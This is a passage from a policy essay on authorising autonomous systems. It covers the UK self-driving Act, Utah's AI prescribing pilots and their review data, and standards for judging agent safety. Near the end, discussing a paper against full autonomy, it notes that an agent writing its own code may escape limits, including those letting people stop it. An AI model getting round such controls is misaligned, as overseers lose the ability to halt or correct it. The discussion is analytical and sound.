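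Someone asleep in the back of a driverless taxi has done nothing wrong, and the operator must handle any problem, but someone asleep in the driving seat of a car that may need them to drive is in a much worse position. The Department says that a user-in-charge must be awake, but the Act's definition requires only that they be "in position to exercise control", so a court may have to decide whether a sleeper qualifies. If not, the sleeper has no immunity and may also be guilty of using a vehicle without a driver or licensed oversight. A sleeper who does qualify has immunity until a transition demand runs out.

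If a user-in-charge hears the warning to take over driving but keeps watching a film, they lose their immunity when the time to respond runs out. If the car then stops in its lane as designed, and stopping there is an offence, they can be prosecuted for it. But if the car fails to deal safely with the lack of response and drives into a queue of traffic, they are immune again, because the rules require the vehicle to cope with people who don't respond. The user only has to produce enough evidence to raise this defence, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

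In both cases, the person can be punished under the Act for failing to respond, but the manufacturer is not allowed to rely on their response for safety.

### Safety information, advertising and investigations

An authority cannot judge a vehicle properly if the company hides what it knows. The Act therefore makes it an offence for a self-driving entity, a licensed operator, or a company applying to become either to give the minister false safety information or withhold information it must provide. If a company knows that its cars sometimes fail to detect cyclists at dusk and leaves this out of a required report, the maximum penalty is five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if one of its cars then kills a cyclist it failed to detect at dusk.

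When a company commits the offence, the employee it nominated as responsible for the information is also guilty unless they took all reasonable precautions. So is a senior manager who consented to the offence or connived in it. These people can be sent to prison, although the company cannot. Muse's users have no comparable protection, since Meta reports to the ICO voluntarily.

The Act also restricts advertising, because a driver who wrongly believes that a car can drive itself may stop watching the road. Ministers can reserve certain words and symbols for authorised vehicles, and Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* reports that regulations to do this will take effect on 7 January 2027. A separate offence covers marketing that is likely to confuse people about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself. A company cannot defend itself by showing that its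 car can do so, because an unauthorised vehicle legally counts as unable to drive itself.

When something goes wrong, government inspectors can investigate the cause. They can demand information and, usually with a warrant, search premises and seize evidence. Their purpose is to reduce future risk, so they are not allowed to decide who was to blame, although others may be able to infer it from their findings. The Department for Transport compares them to the bodies that investigate air, rail and marine accidents. Inspectors can also investigate incidents that could have caused harm but didn't, so they may find a fault before it injures anyone.

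### Insurers pay first

An earlier law already in force, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, sets most of the rules on compensation (Simmons & Simmons, *Liability to Licensing*, 2026). If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victims. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

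Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist because its software classified her as a shadow. Under this rule, she claims from the car's insurer, which has the lawyers and engineers to pursue a large manufacturer. Otherwise, she might have to sue the manufacturer herself and prove that the software was defective. According to the Department for Transport, the cover may also extend to the person who would otherwise have been driving, whom compulsory motor insurance normally leaves out. A court may reduce the payment if the injured person contributed to the accident, for instance by not installing an update.

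The insurer still needs to know whether the software or a person was driving, which Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls fundamental to resolving claims. Vehicles will probably have to record when the software starts and stops driving, when a person intervenes and when a collision occurs. The government is considering making companies keep these records for 39 months, which covers the three years people have to bring an injury claim and three months to retrieve the data. It may also require them to share data with insurers. The woman in Boston whose agent booked the wrong flight would benefit from similar rules.

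### What carries over to software agents

Ten short principles can describe most of what a good driver does, but no such list would cover a general-purpose agent like Muse. However, an agent can be certified for particular tasks, much as one driving feature is authorised for particular places and conditions.

Harm caused by an automated vehicle is also easier to notice than harm caused by an AI agent. Sensors detect a collision, the police may attend, and the victim usually knows that something has happened. If an agent chose a poor energy tariff, inspectors would have no incident to investigate and insurers would receive no claim, so regulators would have to look for this kind of harm by sampling agents' work.

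A third difference, which matters less than it seems to, is that an agent may depend on a model developer, a deployer, a bank and several websites, whereas one company can reasonably answer for how a car drives. Cars also contain parts and software from many suppliers, so the Act requires a single named entity to be responsible. In Robb's case, choosing that entity would have been easy, because Meta built the model, ran the agent and owned the marketplace. It would be harder if a user connected one company's agent to another's and the error arose between them. The law could still name the deployer the user dealt with and let it recover its losses from the others, much as a motor insurer does.

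The best reason to borrow from the Act is its principle that whoever takes over a task should take over the duties that go with it. The company that makes the driving decisions can find and fix the faults behind them, unlike a passenger reading a book. Banks such as Wells Fargo are doing the opposite with their new terms. Users still have some duties under this principle. A patient would have to answer questions about their medicines honestly, just as a user-in-charge has to stay sober.

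The rules for transition demands would be fairly easy to adapt to AI agents. A confirmation request should be noticeable, leave enough time to decide and have a safe outcome if the user never answers. A safe outcome is usually easier to arrange for software, because an agent can often just wait, while a car at 70 miles per hour has to do something. But waiting is not always safe. If a user's home insurance policy expires at midnight, the deployer needs to have decided beforehand what the agent will do if the user is asleep.

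The self-driving test would be more demanding, because a deployer would have to show that its agent was safe even if the user approved every request without reading it. Confirmations could still help the agent find out what the user wanted, but they would not count as evidence of safety.

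## How AI systems are being allowed to prescribe for patients

US law divides authority over AI that prescribes medicines between the federal government and the states. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical products companies may sell, and each state decides who may practise medicine there. No single American official can therefore authorise an AI to prescribe, whereas in Britain one minister will be able to authorise a car to drive itself.

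### Devices and practitioners

Under federal law, a medical device is roughly any product, other than a drug, that is meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Software can be a device. The manufacturer says what the device is for and, unless the risk is low, usually has to satisfy the FDA before selling it. The FDA does not decide which doctors are fit to use the device or how they should treat a particular patient.

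The states license doctors, who must pass exams and train under supervision, and a licensing board can later discipline them or take away their licences. States also set each profession's scope of practice, meaning what its members may do. For instance, a pharmacist might be allowed to prescribe a few medicines and a physician nearly all.

An AI that prescribes is a product doing a practitioner's job, so neither product regulation nor professional licensing fits it well. The FDA could examine how well the AI chooses medicines, but its approval would not give the AI the right to prescribe. Federal law requires a prescription to come from a practitioner "licensed by law" and leaves the licensing to the states. A state could grant the right, but its exams and punishments are designed for people who went to medical school and fear losing their careers.

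Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which would put it under state control. Some experts think it falls under the FDA's authority, according to ABC News, and the executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Federal law exempts some software that advises health professionals, as long as the professional can check the basis for the advice. That exemption seems unlikely to cover an AI that sends prescriptions to a pharmacy before any professional has looked at them.

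The FDA has so far not intervened. It took no position when the pilot began, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, and by July it had signalled that it did not plan to, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, thinks the agency may defer to the states, as it has with medical marijuana, or may eventually decide that companies need its authorisation. Zach Boyd, director of Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, said that there are now devices "purporting to practice medicine" and that Utah would take care of its own side.

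### Diabetic eye screening

In April 2018, the FDA allowed a company called IDx to sell IDx-DR as a medical device. It was the first AI system the FDA had authorised to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images. IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness and often has no early symptoms. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

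Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues describe the trial behind this decision in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). They recruited 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Staff with no experience of eye imaging photographed the patients' eyes after about four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, and specialists at an independent reading centre graded these images without seeing the software's results.

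The researchers had decided in advance that, to pass, the software had to detect more than 85% of patients with more than mild retinopathy and correctly clear more than 82.5% of the others. Among the 819 patients with complete results, it detected 173 of the 198 with more than mild retinopathy (87%) and cleared 556 of the other 621 (90%).

This is good evidence because the trial tested the finished product on the exact job it would do, with the sort of staff who would use it. The specialists' grades also gave an independent standard for judging the software. The 25 patients it missed would have been told to come back in a year, which is a real harm, but a limited one for most people.

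The software's job was also very narrow. It gave one of two answers and did not treat patients, so anyone it referred went on to see a specialist. The FDA therefore allowed it only to diagnose, and nobody had to decide whether software could hold a doctor's power to prescribe.

### What Utah agreed with Doctronic

Doctronic took the state route. Its contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), but the parties had signed it in October 2025. The contract includes Doctronic's proposal, so the company must keep the promises it made there.

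The main term lets Doctronic's AI authorise a pharmacist to renew a Utah resident's verified prescription. For this use only, the state's licensing division promises not to enforce the law against practising without a licence. It also relaxes some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep medical records and give patients access to them. Doctronic must log every decision for reviewers, but patients might have trouble finding out why the AI approved a renewal.

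The waiver also protects some doctors. Each renewal must name a doctor as the prescriber, and the division will not take action against a doctor who relied on the AI and did nothing beyond being named. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* assures patients that licensed professionals carry responsibility and that the standards for them are "untouched". This is too reassuring, because although the standards may still exist, the state has agreed not to enforce some of them against the named prescriber.

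The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician originally prescribed the medicine and it is on a list of about 190 drugs. It may not start or change a treatment, or renew a controlled substance. After a certain number of renewals, which depends on the medicine, the patient has to see a clinician.

Before approving anything, the AI must check a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label against the patient's identity and the national pharmacy database. It then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests that are due. Most of these checks depend on the patient's answers, so someone who has forgotten an old stomach ulcer, or doesn't know that it matters, may pass them.

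Before the AI handles their request, patients must acknowledge disclosures explaining who Doctronic is, that they are talking to an AI, how the company will use their data, and how to complain to the state. They can ask for a human doctor at any point. The required disclosures do not include how often doctors disagree with the AI, which a patient deciding whether to ask for a doctor would probably most want to know.

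Doctronic's monthly reports to the Office must include the number of renewals the AI accepted and refused, how many of each a doctor reviewed, the share of the AI's decisions that the doctor endorsed (the agreement rate), and a random sample of cases. Doctronic must also pass on complaints and any harm it becomes aware of, but a patient hospitalised with a bleed may not think to tell the company that renewed the prescription.

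Either side can end the agreement at any time, for any reason, and Doctronic's protection ends with the agreement. The state can therefore withdraw its permission much more easily than it could take away a doctor's licence.

The agreement does not "waive or modify any legal remedies" available to people the AI injures, and a separate clause preserves third parties' remedies too. But these clauses create no new rights, so an injured patient still has to show that the law gives them a claim against Doctronic.

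### The three phases of review

Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Its leading diagnosis matched in 81% of cases. These consultations were not renewals, so the study says fairly little about the job Utah was being asked to authorise. The state planned to collect the missing evidence by withdrawing doctors gradually:

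1. **Approval beforehand.** For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. **Review afterwards.** For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals itself and a doctor reviews every one later.
3. **Sampling.** From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including the agreement rate, but sets no minimum scores. Utah's later agreements do set minimums. Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants, must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to a briefing by the Utah Department of Commerce. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second.

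The Office has since made Doctronic's first step harder. According to its FAQ, doctors must now approve 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before they can switch to reviewing that group's prescriptions afterwards, and the Office must approve the switch. The change is sensible because 250 renewals of cholesterol tablets would reveal little about how well the AI handles blood thinners. The drug list has at least nine groups, so if the Office uses those groups, doctors will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before the AI can handle the whole list alone.

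Origo reported that doctors were still approving every renewal in October. The agreement's 12-month term also ended that month. According to the FAQ, the Office decides on any continuation. The FAQ does not announce one.

### The first five months of data

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the results that Utah released after five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28% to a doctor, who considered 69% of those escalations appropriate.

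| AI's decision | Doctor's view | Share of all requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renew | Agreed | 65.5% |
| Renew | Wanted more information first | 6.5% |
| Escalate | Appropriate | 19.3% |
| Escalate | Too cautious | 8.7% |

Doctors endorsed what the AI did in about 85% of all requests. Most of the remaining 15% were unnecessary escalations, which take up time but are otherwise harmless. The 6.5% of requests in which the AI was ready to renew a prescription but the doctor first wanted something else, such as a laboratory result, matter much more. Once doctors review renewals after they are issued, the patient could be taking the medicine before anyone asks for the test.

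Many of these disagreements were probably minor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, states that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated each disagreement on a published scale of medical risk and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck the state showed to the medical board, reports that the reviewing clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

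Even so, a 91% agreement rate on renewals would fall well short of what Legion has to achieve. It is also a weaker measure than the one in the eye-screening trial, where specialists worked from better images than the software had. Doctronic's reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they might not have noticed if it failed to ask about a symptom. Reviewers who see the AI's recommendation may also defer to it, as the doctors in Pakistan did when ChatGPT was wrong.

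TechTarget does not give the number of cases, so it is impossible to judge how reliable the percentages are. The total may be small, because doctors were still reviewing every renewal at that point and the original agreement limited this phase to 250 patients. But the Office can extend the phase, so it may have included more than 250.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned about it only after it went live. They argued mainly that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because somebody has to consider the dose, side effects, new interactions and whether the medicine still works. Patients who keep renewing without this review may spend months or years on treatment that no longer suits them.

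The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), Boyd and Mark Steinagel, the head of the licensing division, wrote that the pilot already met the normal standard of care because a doctor was approving every renewal. They said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the AI was required to make the checks the board was worried about. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory, and suggested in a footnote that it had sidestepped the state's open meetings law by writing its letter outside a public meeting.

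The reply deals well with the risk to patients in April, but its best argument applies only while doctors must approve renewals beforehand. The pilot is meant to end that requirement, and the board was also objecting to that goal.

The drug list also lends some support to the board's complaint about consultation. Utah later removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones, and butalbital, a potentially habit-forming barbiturate used in some headache pills. The agreement had specified medicines with low potential for abuse. A board of practising doctors might well have questioned both drugs before the launch. The FAQ does not mention removing the blood thinners on the original list, such as apixaban, which can be dangerous for patients with stomach ulcers or internal bleeding, according to The Insider, a Russian news site.

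The board compared the AI with a careful doctor who reassesses the patient at every renewal, but Doctronic's proposal says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If so, an AI that asks about side effects every time may check more than a busy clinic does. The Office also compared the AI with ordinary practice in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), when it considered whether the AI should need access to patients' health records.

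The board has gained some influence since then. It set up a working group on AI that meets regularly with the Office, which now takes proposals to the group before approving them.

### Nolla Health and new prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began offering AI-generated prescriptions for acne in Utah. Nolla's AI makes the initial prescribing decision, whereas Doctronic's renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The patient scans their face with the app and enters their medical history. The software scores the acne from clear to severe, chooses one of eight creams, gels or similar treatments, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy.

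HealthDay (2026) reports that the app costs about $5 a month and custom-mixed medicines about $50 a month, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300. It also reports that Nolla was the first company to meet the medical board before getting approval. As a result, a doctor chosen by the board oversees the prescription reviews. This is better than having the company's own doctors judge its AI, since their employer has an interest in a high agreement rate.

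For the first 100 patients, doctors review every prescription before it goes out. The FAQ and Holland & Knight both say two doctors must do this. For the next 400, the AI sends the prescriptions and doctors review them weekly. After that, they check at least 10% once a month.

To advance, Nolla must reach at least 95% agreement and miss no "hard stops", which are cases where the AI must not prescribe and has to block the request or pass it to a doctor. Examples include patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. The hard-stop rule is needed because an agreement rate treats all errors alike. With 100 patients, Nolla could have five disagreements and still reach 95%. Five disagreements about which gel to use would be trivial, but one prescription for a pregnant woman who should not have the drug might not be. Under the hard-stop rule, that one error would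 stop Nolla from advancing and keep doctors in place.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the AI may do | Renew about 190 common medicines | Renew certain psychiatric medicines | Diagnose acne and prescribe eight topical treatments |
| Doctors approve beforehand | 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Doctors review all cases afterwards | 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests | 400 patients |
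| Later checks | 5–10% a month | Random sample each month | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement needed | No figure in the signed agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

Nolla's AI goes further legally than Doctronic's, because no human has ever prescribed the medicine to that patient, but it is probably safer medically. The most likely side effects of its treatments are redness, dryness and peeling, and a weekly review would catch most mistakes before they did much damage. A week on the wrong dose of a blood thinner, however, could kill someone. The Office says it becomes less willing to test a use as the possible harm grows and gets harder to undo. By that rule, which drugs an AI can prescribe should matter more than whether the prescription is new, and Doctronic's agreement should have had the strictest pass mark of the three agreements.

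Nolla's app might also count as a medical device. Like IDx-DR, it examines images and reaches a conclusion about disease, but it also chooses a treatment. Utah's agreement cannot exempt it from federal law, so the FDA could still decide that it needs authorisation.

### Licensing AI as a practitioner

According to Utah's FAQ, a pilot in the state's sandbox can run for 12 months, with up to two one-year extensions, after which the state must change the law or let the old rules apply again. One proposal is to license clinical AI much as states license doctors.

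Eric Bressman, the doctor who likened Utah's waiver to a medical licence, argues in a Health Affairs article summarised by TechTarget that AI tools increasingly work like clinicians, so medicine needs common standards for deciding when they are ready to practise. He points out that standards for doctors arose to protect patients from uneven training and unproven practitioners. ABC News reports that he and other experts do not oppose AI prescribing but want it to meet requirements as rigorous as those for humans.

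Utah is considering a version of this. Its slides for the medical board outline a model in which the FDA would evaluate an AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then enforce standards as it does for doctors. New doctors treat patients under supervision during a residency, and the phases of Utah's pilots already somewhat resemble one. The slides also list alternatives, such as having AI practise permanently under a doctor's oversight.

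Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Many follow a template from the Cicero Institute, according to The Insider. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, founded the institute. In Congress, the Healthy Technology Act, which David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let an AI count as a prescriber if a state had authorised it to prescribe and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it.

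Licensing is attractive because it could replace the separate pass marks in Utah's agreements with one standard of competence for each kind of task. Oversight would also continue after approval, since a board could investigate complaints and restrict or withdraw the licence. States already license people to do part of a doctor's job. Utah has given some prescribing powers to nurse practitioners, pharmacists and others, so it could license an AI to renew blood-pressure tablets and nothing else.

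Passing a medical exam is better evidence of ability in a person than in an AI. People who can answer the questions usually have other abilities that the exam doesn't test, such as noticing that a patient is confused. An AI might answer every question correctly and lack those abilities, so examiners would need to test it directly on the work it will do, as the eye-screening trial did.

A fault in a licensed AI could also harm many more patients than a careless doctor could, because it could affect everyone who uses the system on the same day. An update changes every copy at once, so a licence would have to belong to a particular version, or the state would need rules about which changes require a new test. The FDA has long experience of reviewing changes to products, while medical boards have almost none, which is a good reason to involve both.

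Unlike a human prescriber, software has no career to lose, so the threat of discipline has to apply to the company. Losing a licence would hurt a company that gets its income from one AI, but the company might apply again with a new version. A board would therefore need the power to consider the company's record as well as the product's.

### Mello's concerns about accountability and scope

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford University, examined the pilot in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). She worries about who will be held responsible for mistakes and how far the AI's role will expand. She sits on the advisory group Utah has since set up for AI in healthcare.

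Normally, the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. Mello finds the agreement unclear about how accountable Doctronic is when the AI makes a mistake. She told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts have not settled this, mainly because nobody has asked them to decide it. The clause preserving patients' remedies doesn't help much, because it is unclear what those remedies are.

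Utah has tried to reduce the problem. According to its FAQ, companies must carry insurance covering AI-related harm or be able to cover the cost themselves, and may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms. Doctronic has a malpractice policy that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician. Patients must still win their claims, but these measures make it more likely that money will be available if they do.

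Mello's other concern is "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an AI system that people have already accepted, without the scrutiny it received at first. Doctronic's founders say they want their AI to do more. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Matt Pavelle, the chief executive, said he hoped to add diabetes medicines and GLP-1s, a class that includes popular weight-loss drugs, once the system had been proved safe and effective. His co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, imagines the AI ordering tests and analysing the results, so that each doctor could look after thousands more patients.

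Most of the growth so far has happened publicly. Doctronic cannot add a service without written approval from the Office, and companies that wanted to offer different services had to sign their own agreements. The state has also narrowed Doctronic's list. But AI prescribing in Utah went from renewals to new diagnoses in about ten months, and the slides refer to roughly 40 further proposals. Each one can look like a small step from the last, so it is important to judge a proposal by what it could do to patients rather than by how closely it resembles something already approved.

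Doctronic's proposal promises regular updates to its AI and says that results from patients will feed back into the AI's training. The agreement does not require the doctors' reviews to start again after an update, so doctors could approve 250 prescriptions from one version, and a different version could then begin prescribing without their review.

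## How safe an agent must be before it is authorised

Utah's prescribing pilots have different pass marks, and Doctronic's signed agreement has none. To choose a pass mark, an authority first has to decide what to compare the agent with. It could use any of four standards:

- **A competent human.** Over many cases, the agent must do no more harm than a capable person doing the same job. Britain's "careful and competent" driver is a standard of this kind.
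- **A professional under the standard of care.** In a malpractice case, a court takes one decision and asks whether a reasonably careful professional could have made it. A good average record is no defence. For an agent, this standard would rule out mistakes that no careful professional would make, even rare ones.
- **What the user would otherwise have.** The agent must leave its users better off than they would be without it, whether the alternative is a specialist, a rushed clinic or nothing.
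- **No full autonomy.** However well the agent performs, it may not take consequential actions without human control.

John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, thinks an AI that practises medicine alone should meet the same high standards as humans, and doubts that it can (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*, 2026). *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) suggests something similar for other fields, where regulators may need to make clear that certain actions carry the same duty to the client whether a human or an AI performs them.

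Utah's officials more often compare the AI with what patients have now. Margaret Busse, who runs the state's commerce department, argues in KSL's *The trust factor* that AI renewal is safer than the status quo. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but nothing in the pilot's results supports his claim.

### Utah's memorandum on health records

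In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's health records before renewing a prescription. The AI normally has only a list of medicines that pharmacies have dispensed. A full record might also show that the patient's kidneys are failing, or that a hospital stopped the medicine last week.

The memorandum compares what the AI knows about a patient with what other prescribers know. Telehealth doctors often renew medicines for patients whose records they have never seen. In busy clinics, a covering clinician may work through a queue of requests with little review of each one. Utah lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of a non-controlled medicine, usually for up to 30 days, without the prescriber's approval. The Office concluded that a strict records requirement would hold the AI to a standard that several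 ordinary services don't meet.

It also admitted that the comparison is incomplete. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. Records matter most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's patients have. The pharmacist's refill is also a stopgap, whereas Doctronic can renew prescriptions for 90 days at a time.

The Office considered whether to require access to records or a telehealth appointment, encourage either one, or change nothing. It recommended encouragement. On a patient's first or second visit, Doctronic would suggest retrieving the records or booking a free telehealth appointment, and would note the reason if the patient declined. The Office feared that a strict requirement would exclude many of the people the pilot could help most.

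The Office's reasons for thinking the extra risk small are less convincing. One was that doctors were still approving every renewal, but this safeguard was temporary, and the state had also cited it to the medical board. Another was that the drug list already left out the medicines for which records matter most. Yet in the same memorandum the Office proposes requiring up-to-date laboratory results for blood thinners such as apixaban, and a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill for patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic. The Office therefore seems to think that a list of past prescriptions is not enough for these medicines, at least.

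Judging an agent against current practice can also mean accepting that practice's bad habits. If clinics approve refills too hastily, an equally hasty AI would meet the standard. The comparison is still useful because it stops officials from judging the AI against an ideal doctor, the kind few patients have.

### The access argument

The best argument for accepting a less than perfect agent concerns people who have no good alternative:

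1. Many people who cannot check an agent's work also cannot get a professional to do the work for them.
2. Waiting for help, or going without it, harms them.
3. An agent that sometimes makes mistakes may do less harm than that.
4. An authority that insists on professional performance may therefore leave these people worse off.

Omaar (2026) argues in *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* that keeping AI out of healthcare does not necessarily make healthcare safe.

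The Office's memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. National estimates range from 9.7% to about 25%, depending on the survey. New patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while Doctronic can handle an eligible renewal request in minutes and charged $4 per renewal at launch.

But someone without a regular doctor may be able to use telehealth, urgent care or a pharmacist's emergency refill. The Office listed these services to show how little other prescribers know, but they also mean that patients often have an alternative to AI. Doctronic's patients must already have a prescription, so the pilot does not reach people who have never managed to see a clinician.

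**How much harm comes from going without?** The memorandum cites estimates that failing to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100–300 billion in avoidable costs. Faster renewals could prevent only some of this. Doctronic's chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription, including being unable to afford the medicine. The legal scholar Sara Gerke and two colleagues point out that side effects, complicated regimens and poor understanding of health information also stop people taking their medicines. Automated renewal alone cannot fix these problems, according to *Paper: Autonomous AI-based drug prescribing rife with potential problems*, a University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign news release about their article.

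The inconvenience of renewing a prescription sometimes does some good, too. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* notes that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check for other problems. A patient who always renews online may miss a cancer screening.

The premise that the agent is better than the alternative needs evidence about patients' health, and there is little so far. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had no robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages. It had postponed most measurements of benefit until later phases.

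The first reviewing doctor accepted the AI's recommendation 91% of the time, Fierce Healthcare reports. When that doctor wanted more information before a renewal, a second doctor considered the case, and at least one of the two accepted the recommendation 97% of the time. But second opinions seem to have gone only to cases where the first doctor had objected, so they could only raise the figure. Agreement between doctors and an AI also doesn't measure whether patients end up healthier than they would have been with telehealth.

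Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, objects to collecting this evidence after launch. He wants developers to show competence first, on tests designed for the ways AI fails, such as inventing facts or telling users what they want to hear. He is surely right about a medicine like apixaban, but for acne cream, a closely watched trial with real patients may be the only practical way to find out whether an AI improves access.

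### Better alternatives and two-tier services

Even if all three premises hold, a state could improve the alternative to using an agent. *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*, on the medical blog Guts and Growth, includes a passage from an article by Gerke and colleagues which says that automated refill programmes have already helped patients keep taking blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes medicines. A state might also let pharmacists renew more medicines for longer. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group that supported the medical board's call to suspend the pilot, argues that a shortage of professionals cannot justify weaker safeguards.

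This objection is strong when the better alternative is cheap and ready to use. It is much weaker when the alternative is a plan to train more doctors, which would not help a patient who runs out of tablets on Friday. A fair comparison would include whatever the state could realistically offer during the authorisation, which lasts at most three years in Utah's sandbox.

A second worry is that richer patients will keep their doctors while poorer ones will have to use the AI. Nolla's app already costs far less than a visit to a dermatologist, and a cheap, second-best service may still be far better than none. But if insurers or governments then stop paying for doctors, the care available without the agent gets worse, and an agent that once failed the comparison with that care could pass without improving.

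An authority can guard against this by setting the comparison at the start and by making a human available to every user. Utah does the second by letting patients in any active pilot ask for a free telehealth consultation with a doctor at any hour, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. This helps patients who suspect something is wrong, but many lay users won't know when to ask.

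### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) rejects the idea that good enough performance could justify full autonomy. The paper ranks AI systems by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between set paths, picks tools, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

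The paper's argument is roughly that each step up in autonomy transfers control from people to the system. As long as developers write the tools, they can limit what the agent does with them, for example by blocking contact with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may get around those limits, including the ones that let people stop it. Actions that are safe individually may also combine in harmful ways, and people trust a system too much once it is usually right. The paper finds no clear benefit from the top level that outweighs these risks, and favours "semi-autonomous" agents, over which people keep some control.

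Mitchell and colleagues reached this view by reviewing research and product descriptions under 14 headings, such as privacy and efficiency. They did not measure how often agents cause harm. Their most vivid example is from 1980, when American computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Trained people discovered the error by checking independent warning systems, so the example supports oversight by qualified people much better than it supports asking a lay user to press "approve".

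Some researchers favour full autonomy because they think it would help explain human intelligence or correct for human irrationality. Others hope that AI with general human-level abilities could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that even such an AI should remain under some human control.

A more practical reply is that the paper covers a narrower class of agents than its title suggests. It defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". An AI that renewed prescriptions from a fixed list with no doctor involved would not meet this definition, because it could not give itself new powers. The definition is also a little inconsistent with the paper's ranking, which puts any agent that writes and runs code at the top. That would include the coding agents developers now use every day, even when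 they work inside a locked environment.

The access argument is another reply. Mitchell and colleagues compare more autonomy with less, but someone with no doctor is choosing between an autonomous agent and no help at all. In addition, human control adds safety only if the human can use it, and most of Anthropic's testers let a dangerous command through.

Other writers, including Ritchie and colleagues, suggest requiring human approval only for certain types of action. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez (2026) would let AI support lower-risk work such as monitoring, but want a pharmacist explicitly involved when treatment starts or a dose changes. That requirement would rule out the later phases of Nolla's pilot, in which the AI starts treatments by itself.

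Mitchell and colleagues argue convincingly that no deployer should offer the public an agent that can remove its own limits. An authority can adopt that rule alongside any of the other three standards. But a ban on every unsupervised action needs a further argument, and the best one is probably the possibility of correlated failure.

### One fault, many patients

In a correlated failure, one cause produces many errors at once. Doctors can also share a mistake, for instance when a guideline is wrong, but a faulty update can affect every user of an agent overnight.

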